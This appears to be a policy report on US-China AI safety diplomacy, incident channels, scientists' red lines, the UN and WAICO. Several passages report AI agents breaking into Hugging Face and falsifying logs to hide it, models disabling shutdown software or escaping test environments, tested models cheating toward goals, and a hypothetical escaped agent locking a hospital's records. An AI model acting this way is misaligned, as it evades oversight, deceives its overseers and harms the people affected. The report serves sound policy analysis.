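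The power to stop a laboratory is useful only if officials know when to use it. China's filing system doesn't check for models' most dangerous abilities, and it doesn't cover research or models that a company uses only internally. The company could report a problem to officials, but its managers would have good reason to play it down. In the United States, a journalist, an outside evaluator or a victim might reveal the problem anyway, as Hugging Face did. A Chinese victim might keep quiet, or the authorities might tell it to.

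Censorship in China makes the subject harder to discuss. In his post, Liu wrote that AI might lead to a kind of communism in which everyone lives much better, then broke off because he was worried about the censors, even though the remark was hopeful and concerned the party's own ideal. A researcher who thought his company was about to lose control of a model would have more to worry about, and without a free press he would have few places to take the story. The American system gives more people a chance to raise the alarm, though it doesn't guarantee safety.

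If Chinese companies were ahead and still published the weights of their best models, defenders would lose the months they now have to prepare. The companies might stop publishing them, since a company in the lead has less need to give its work away. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models private. Beijing could also forbid such releases, but that would mean holding back a Chinese company that was beating the Americans, a decision it has never faced.

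## What have talks between Washington and Beijing achieved?

Both governments confirm they have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should discuss AI, and that each should warn the other of AI incidents. American officials have also announced an agreement on military AI, but the only evidence of it so far is their own remarks. There is no public evidence that the talks have changed how either country develops or uses AI.

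### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who then worked for Biden's National Security Council and later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American delegation with a State Department official. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. According to the governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second round.

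No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025, probably partly because the two sides had come to the first round wanting to discuss different things, as the American complaints about Beijing's delegation suggest. Senior officials in the next administration at first mocked AI safety, and official talks on AI did not resume until 2026.

Biden and Xi reached one more agreement at a summit in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the news was mainly that China had joined them.

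Neither side gave up much by making the promise, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Outsiders also have no way to check whether it is being kept. It still has some value, because an official in either country who wanted to automate a launch, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system, would have to argue against a public statement by a past or present leader.

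### The Beijing summit and Mythos

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing begins with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi was still using in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the news about AI, and The Standard reported that Beijing later confirmed it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two leaders had agreed their governments should hold a dialogue on AI.

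Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only a month before. People who deal with officials on both sides think the model made the talks more likely, and the timing fits. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, and the model's hacking skills gave them good reason to. But Guo didn't mention Mythos, and AI was on the agenda anyway. Before the visit, a review from Fudan University in Shanghai had already discussed whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. Mythos probably made officials more willing to talk about AI safety, but it is hard to say whether the talks would have happened without it.

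By Fudan's standard, the Beijing summit was another procedural breakthrough, because the leaders had only agreed to have a dialogue.

### The Washington summit

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. A few days before the visit, Bessent discussed trade and AI with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic relations with Washington. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

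After the summit, the two governments published almost identical promises to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording, so these are the firmest results of the year. Both texts also refer to the "next exchange", due by November according to the White House and in November according to Beijing, so both governments presumably counted the September talks as the first.

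The two governments differed over the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a statement carried by the Chinese news site Sina, China's foreign ministry said only that it valued the American position and respected the American wording. Beijing's own text uses "AI". The name itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with American officials' accounts of what Xi has agreed to.

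ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. This may help if one side mistakes a stray AI agent's intrusion for an attack.

Trump made clear that weekend that he had not agreed to slow AI down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". A government can refuse to slow AI down and still want to control it, but the two aims would conflict if companies reached a point where they could keep control only by pausing. Trump has ruled out such a pause, and Xi has not promised one.

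### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest description so far of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he told an audience in New York that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Neither topic appears in the promises published in September. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also said the countries were establishing the incident channel, so it was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the summit.

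Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It is unclear whether their officials also held the promised exchange on AI. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation about AI as the exchange. The leaders' meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

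Neither government has made public any agenda or working groups for the AI dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the leaders set up in May, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

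According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Trump brought Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his trade representative and several White House aides to the talks. Xi brought He Lifeng, the foreign and finance ministers, the head of the economic planning agency and senior party officials. The newspaper names nobody from China's internet regulator (the CAC) or science ministry, and nobody on either side whose job is to test AI models.

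Beijing published an account the same day. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks. They also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship. Washington had not published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly afterwards, so the American version comes mainly from interviews. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they hadn't discussed definitions. He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and a day later he announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump also said there that "whoever wins SI wins".

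| Result | What Washington says | What Beijing says |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Agreed | Agreed |
| An official dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchanging methods of testing models | Bessent expects it | Not among its September promises |
| "Moderate" regulation or "joint guardrails" | Trump, in interviews and at a press conference | Only a general call to guard against AI's risks |
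| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, in an interview | Only a general call for human control of AI |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is meant to stop an accident from becoming a conflict. Suppose an American company is testing how well an agent can hack, and the agent escapes and locks the records of a hospital in Chengdu, China, forcing surgeons to cancel operations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on accidents like this, which do serious physical or economic harm.

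Washington must know about the escape before it can warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, though California has a state one. Even then, a company that has lost track of its agent may not know that the agent is in a hospital. OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents had tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

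The hospital would report much faster. China has a four-hour rule for reporting serious cyber incidents, so officials in Beijing might know the same day that a hospital was under attack, possibly from American servers. They could then wait days for an explanation from Washington, because nobody there would have one. This is the most dangerous gap, and a better telephone line would not close it.

The two governments would also have to agree on when to send a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Under that rule, the Americans should warn Beijing as soon as they knew the agent had entered a Chinese network, perhaps before it had locked anything. If they waited for serious harm, the warning would come too late to protect the hospital, though they could still tell Beijing that the attack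 was an accident. But agents may get into foreign systems often, and officials who receive warnings every week may stop reading them carefully. The governments could send routine notices for break-ins and make urgent calls only for harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

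The channel also needs people to send and answer messages. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Neither version of the sentence that announced the channel in September names an office. Even a named office may not answer, as when China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

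In a useful message, the Americans would tell the Chinese when the agent had escaped, which internet addresses it was using and how to shut it out. They would also assure the Chinese that nobody had ordered the attack. That assurance matters most for preventing a conflict, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The Americans could support the assurance with the company's logs, though these would be poor evidence if the agent had tampered with them.

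Logs could also reveal secrets, such as how capable the model is and which software flaw it used to get in. A foreign intelligence service could exploit that flaw elsewhere before anyone repaired it. The company's lawyers and the American intelligence agencies would therefore want to remove much of what the hospital needs. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of technical details that each will always send, which would avoid an argument during an emergency.

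If a Chinese company's agent disabled an American hospital instead, Beijing's position would be worse in one respect, because China's four-hour rule probably wouldn't require a company to report what its agent had done abroad. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, no developer would see the attack. The victim's government could still use the channel to ask whether the other side knew anything, which might prevent a wrong accusation.

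### Who would talk to whom?

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and that he created the dialogue with He Lifeng. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which would help in an emergency. But Bessent's Treasury Department doesn't test AI models, and He Lifeng deals with Washington mainly on trade.

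Bessent is in charge of the AI dialogue, but he needs the American government's testing experts, who work at CAISI, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Bessent and Lutnick have been at odds over chips. In November Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not putting a company suspected of smuggling chips on a trade blacklist, though he has since played down the disagreement.

China's expertise is spread even more widely, across the foreign ministry, the CAC, the industry and science ministries, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which does much of the testing. CnAISDA, which seems to be CAISI's natural counterpart, has no power over companies. To find out whether Chinese testers had seen a model sabotage its own shutdown, an American would probably have to ask several of these bodies, and might need a vice premier's permission to get an answer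 from any of them.

This is why it matters who attends the talks. A diplomat can set out a country's position but probably can't explain why a test failed to reveal a dangerous ability, and a tester who can explain it may not be allowed to. Only people who run or closely follow the tests can correct the false impressions that worry Matt Sheehan, and they need permission in advance to discuss the tests. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would depend on such people more than any other part of the dialogue would.

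The present arrangement also ties AI safety to trade. NDTV reported that Bessent's and Rubio's departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions, which Washington released three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027. Lizzi Lee's question about how they could cooperate under chip controls is harder to answer when China is discussing safety with officials whose departments helped draft those controls. This overlap could be useful if the two governments ever want to bargain over chips and safety together. But if the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may too. Talks between technical staff with their own standing instructions would have a better chance of continuing.

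### Information, behaviour and commitments

The talks have probably helped most with exchanging information, though this is hard to judge from outside. In Geneva, each side explained its approach to AI risk, and they exchanged views again in 2026. Neither government is publicly known to have told the other about an incident before the press reported it, or to have shared test results. Experts told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that even a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would show that both countries were serious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit".

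The talks have had the least effect on behaviour. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because of break-ins by its own agents, and nothing suggests that the talks contributed. Both governments acted on AI between the September and November summits, but mostly by restricting what the other could get. China proposed export controls on AI in October, and the United States tightened access to chips in November.

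The nuclear statement is the only commitment that limits what a government may do with AI. The dialogue and the channel are promises to communicate. None of the three requires anyone to test a model or delay a release.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that cooperation is hard because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Even so, he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson expects no breakthroughs soon but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. A working incident channel would be a good test of her view, since neither side would have to give up any AI to have one.

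### Military AI beyond nuclear weapons

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be the broadest commitment of all, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz.

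Bessent's two versions also mean different things. If humans had to be involved in every military decision, both navies would have to change how they use guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. If the rule covers only "major" operations, somebody has to define "major". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation were enough, a general could send out a thousand drones that choose their own targets without breaking the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

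United Daily News names no defence official on either side of the Shenzhen talks, although the armed forces would have to carry out the agreement. Both militaries are moving towards more automation. Less than a week after the Washington summit, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The Chinese military also hopes to use AI to make decisions faster. In June Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

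In Shenzhen the leaders also discussed nuclear weapons. They and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump wants three-way talks on limiting nuclear arsenals and says Xi likes the idea, though he admits an agreement would be very hard to reach.

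The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. An AI could still analyse radar data, wrongly conclude that missiles were on their way and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. A human would be in control, as both governments have promised, but would have little chance to discover the error.

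## What have scientists, summits and the United Nations added?

Leading scientists from China and the West have agreed on a short list of things no AI should be able to do, and the Chinese and US governments have both signed general declarations on AI. Neither the list nor the declarations bind developers. The two governments also increasingly disagree about where countries should discuss AI. China wants the United Nations at the centre and has founded its own organisation in Shanghai, while the United States rejects global governance of AI.

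### What unofficial talks can do

In a Track 2 dialogue, scholars, scientists or former officials from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. They can admit weaknesses in their own side's position and try out ideas that a diplomat would need permission to mention. They can also keep meeting when official talks stop, as they did after the Geneva round of 2024. But they can't promise anything, and they may not know what their own companies or armed forces are doing. They are also often people who already worry about AI, so their agreement may not reflect opinion at home.

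*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes such talks during a visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, with six days of presentations and private meetings about losing control of AI. Steven Kelly, a former White House official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, presented a method that intelligence analysts use to look for early signs of a crisis. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, a researcher who once worked at OpenAI, explained how several layers of monitoring, including other AI systems, could help people oversee an AI too complex for them to check alone.

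The visitors concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They don't name the Chinese people they met or report what anyone told them. This is normal for private talks, but it means the only evidence that the trip was useful is the visitors' own opinion. Trump and Xi agreed on an official AI dialogue less than three weeks later. The visit is very unlikely to have caused this, because the White House was already planning to raise AI at the summit.

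Tsinghua University in Beijing hosts much of this activity. Its Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In July 2025 the centre co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, along with another Tsinghua institute, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and Concordia AI. Fourteen months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. No public evidence links the two events, but the officials designing the channel could at least consult people who have already thought about such problems together.

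### The scientists' red lines

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. The participants asked governments to register AI systems above a certain level of capability, define red lines, and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

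In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five such lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

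Several of these concern what an AI can do, so developers could in principle test for them before harm occurs. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot of room for argument. In Venice that September, participants asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and called on developers to show that their systems were safe.

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Fu Ying among the signatories. Others were Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; and researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In earlier statements the group had described the danger as mostly in the future, but this time the signatories said that some systems were already able and inclined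 to undermine their developers' control.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, they came close to crossing the fourth red line, and may have crossed it, depending on how much damage counts as serious. Under the Ditchley proposal, a system that crossed a line would have to be shut down at once. But no government had adopted these lines, so nobody had to decide whether the agents had crossed one, and OpenAI chose its own response.

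The clearest sign of the dialogues' influence is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia. Its first version was close to the Beijing list and included self-replication and deception. But people from both organisations signed the Shanghai statement, so the overlap partly reflects the same people repeating their ideas. Influence on official policy would be more significant. The criteria in China's proposed export ban on AI attack tools include self-replication and escape from test environments, but officials could have got those from the news about OpenAI. The ban would also apply only to exports, whereas the scientists want nobody to build such systems.

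Chinese scientists have access to senior leaders. In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to Concordia AI, the official accounts of Hinton's meetings omit which risks came up. At the Shanghai conference that month, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that an AI that runs its own training could develop beyond what people can foresee or control.

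China has also taken part in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. For the first editions, China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. The report summarises the evidence and recommends no policies, so China's participation gives the two countries a common account of the risks but doesn't commit Beijing to act on them.

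### What China signed at the summits

The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some British Conservatives had objected to inviting China, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent its vice minister of science and technology, who signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed on plans for testing models before release.

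China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign their statement, which was more specific than the Bletchley text. The signatories planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example if it could help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. The Chinese company Zhipu joined 15 other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Two years later, it released GLM-5.2 without a published framework.

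At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was one of 58 countries that supported an appeal for better coordination and for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign. The Americans warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

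In February 2026 all three countries signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. Its commitments were voluntary, and it was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Summit text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Declined | Declined |
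| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Both China and the United States have stayed out of summit texts. China did not sign the most detailed one on catastrophic risks, and the United States did not sign a broad one that required little of anyone. The Bletchley Declaration is still the only one of these texts mainly about the dangers of frontier models that both countries signed.

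### The United Nations

Beijing says it wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this after the Washington summit in September 2026, while calling talks with the United States an "important pathway" to global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The UN suits China because most of its members are developing countries, many of which want cheap Chinese technology. China also gives up little by supporting the UN, since the General Assembly can't make a company test its models.

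The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, as Dawn noted in November 2025 when Xi promoted his own proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders. Two months earlier, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by such bodies to take central control of AI.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments and others discuss AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and neither deals with military AI.

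The United States and China disagreed again at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Americans said heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Neither argument has much to do with stopping a model from escaping or from helping to make a pathogen.

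In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state urged the UN in 2025 to set binding red lines. With China's models now close to the best, she thinks its leaders have more reason to show that they share such concerns. But as long as Washington opposes global rules, the UN could at most bind the countries that aren't in the lead.

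The scientific panel may be more useful, because it doesn't need the two governments to agree on policy. If it said clearly that a test showed a dangerous ability, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as the other's propaganda. But its work overlaps with Bengio's report, and the American vote against its members suggests that Washington may ignore it.

### What WAICO is for

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve were Asian and ten African. The rest were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the Russian outlet 360.ru. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign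 Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. No member of the G7 or the EU had joined when The Business Times published *Waico*.

The organisation is not yet fully running. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, the foreign ministry said three days later that it was still working to get WAICO into operation. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

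RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. A notice from Kazakhstan, carried by Mail.ru, mentions common approaches to safe development, but only for civilian uses. Neither description mentions any power to test frontier models, investigate incidents or delay a release.

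Supporters believe WAICO helps countries that others have left out. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complains that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries have far too little say in it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and said the next day that every country needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

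China is also offering practical help. It plans cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and will let 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings, according to Daily News' *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance*. It has also promised about 5,000 training opportunities. Members seem to have joined mainly for such benefits. Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Uzbekistan hopes to attract foreign expertise and technology. Russia has its own large language models, and a deputy prime minister told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian products abroad.

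Critics see WAICO as a bid by China to write the rules for AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China is courting the Global South to help it set international norms, and that the popularity of its models makes this possible. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get poorer countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been very successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most, but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity before its politics. For example, she thinks it is unlikely to help Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on China.

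Both readings are probably right. Technical standards can help a small country use AI, and if Chinese engineers write them, they also help Chinese companies sell to that country. The Business Times points out that WAICO would not need formal authority for this.

WAICO could do more about catastrophic risk than its listed functions suggest. In 2025 China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for countries to recognise each other's safety tests, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Concordia found no government body in charge of carrying out the plan, and WAICO is an obvious candidate. Members could also tell each other about attacks that used downloaded Chinese models, since the developers can't see those attacks. But to do so, WAICO would have to admit publicly that Chinese open models can be dangerous, which would be awkward for an organisation based in Shanghai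 that promotes open source.

### What other countries could do

Washington may try to make countries choose sides on AI. In August Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to demand that countries stay out of Beijing's framework for AI. A country that left WAICO today would lose little in safety, because the organisation doesn't test anything yet. But forcing countries to choose would confirm the Chinese suspicion that American policy aims to contain China, and it would put pressure on the few countries that have ties to both sides. Kenya, for example, is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. It could bring the network's testing methods into WAICO, which China can't easily do because it isn't in the network.

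In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American companies, Chinese universities and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Such priorities are much easier to agree on than prohibitions, but agreeing on them gives American and Chinese researchers a reason to share results.

Britain's best asset is its AI Security Institute. Chatham House argues that good governance will depend on technical credibility, which the institute has. In July 2026 the institute published research showing that every model it tested, wherever it came from, sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Britain could keep testing American and Chinese models with the same methods and publish the results in a form both governments can check. But it would need permission to examine a closed model such as Alibaba's latest flagship.

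Chinese officials may not regard Britain as neutral. It sided with the United States in Paris, joined the American supply-chain agreement in November 2026 and tests Chinese models together with CAISI. If the British institute invited Chinese testers to repeat its experiments, they could check for themselves whether the results were fair.

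## What could the two agree on, and how could it be checked?

The United States and China could probably agree now on common terms for AI risks, on ways to test models, and on keeping the most dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. This would require them to give up few secrets. Slowing or stopping frontier development together is much harder, because each country would have to check what the other's data centres were doing, and most of the technology for that isn't ready.

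The proposals below run from the least demanding to the most.

| Agreement | What a side gains | What it reveals | Trust or verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk terms | Fewer misunderstood warnings | Its own definitions of danger | Hardly any of either |
| Sharing test methods | Better tests, and evidence that the other side tests at all | How it tests, but not what it found | Some trust, since either side could hold back its best methods |
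| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Fewer attackers with powerful tools | Test results for models due for release | Easy verification for published models, trust for the rest |
| Common red lines | Assurance that the other's developers stop at the same dangers | Test results for unreleased models | Verification inside companies |
| A jointly slowed frontier | Time for safety work without losing ground | The size and purpose of large training runs | Verification in data centres |
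| A halt to superintelligence | An end to the most extreme danger, if the halt holds | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they do, plus some research | Verification in every country that could take part |

### Agreeing on terms and responses

Scholars have already done some of the groundwork. In February 2025 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution proposed 20 risk terms to each other and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Each side wrote its own definitions, so readers can see where they differ, but neither had to accept the other's. By June 2026 each side had published three reports on terminology, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026).

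Liu Chong wants governments to settle such questions officially. He works at CICIR, a Chinese think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, and his proposal appeared days after the September summit. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (2026), a Korean article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, says he thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of abstract red lines, he proposes a system in which the response changes with the risk. The two countries would need common answers to questions such as these:

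- How much may an AI do on its own before that becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- At what point should a developer slow down or stop training?

An invented scale shows how this might work. If a model disabled its shutdown software in a test, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, the developer might only have to tell its regulator. If it broke out of a test environment, as Kimi K3 did, outside testers might have to examine it before training continued. If it got into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did, training would stop. Officials could revise such a scale as the technology changed, but each government could more easily argue that its own company's incident belonged on a lower level.

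Liu presents this as a search for common language, and he says neither side would have to share core technology or model weights. But he also asks when training should stop, and two governments that agreed on the answer would already have the core of a deal to slow AI down. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. That is rather one-sided, since Chinese developers appear to disclose less about their own tests.

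Someone would have to keep the definitions up to date. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

### What testers can share safely

Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing practices, although World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* (2026) notes that he promised no limits on the technology. They would have plenty to compare, including how testers word their requests. Differences in wording probably explain why CAISI and SaferAI got different results for GLM-5.2. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that America has a selfish reason to help China control its AI agents, because a cyberattack that shut down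 much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the whole world.

The usual objection to cooperation is that safety research can also make a rival's AI more powerful. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked at how far this is true in different fields and considered four dangers of working with a rival: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that research on verification and common protocols was easier to share than infrastructure or model evaluations.

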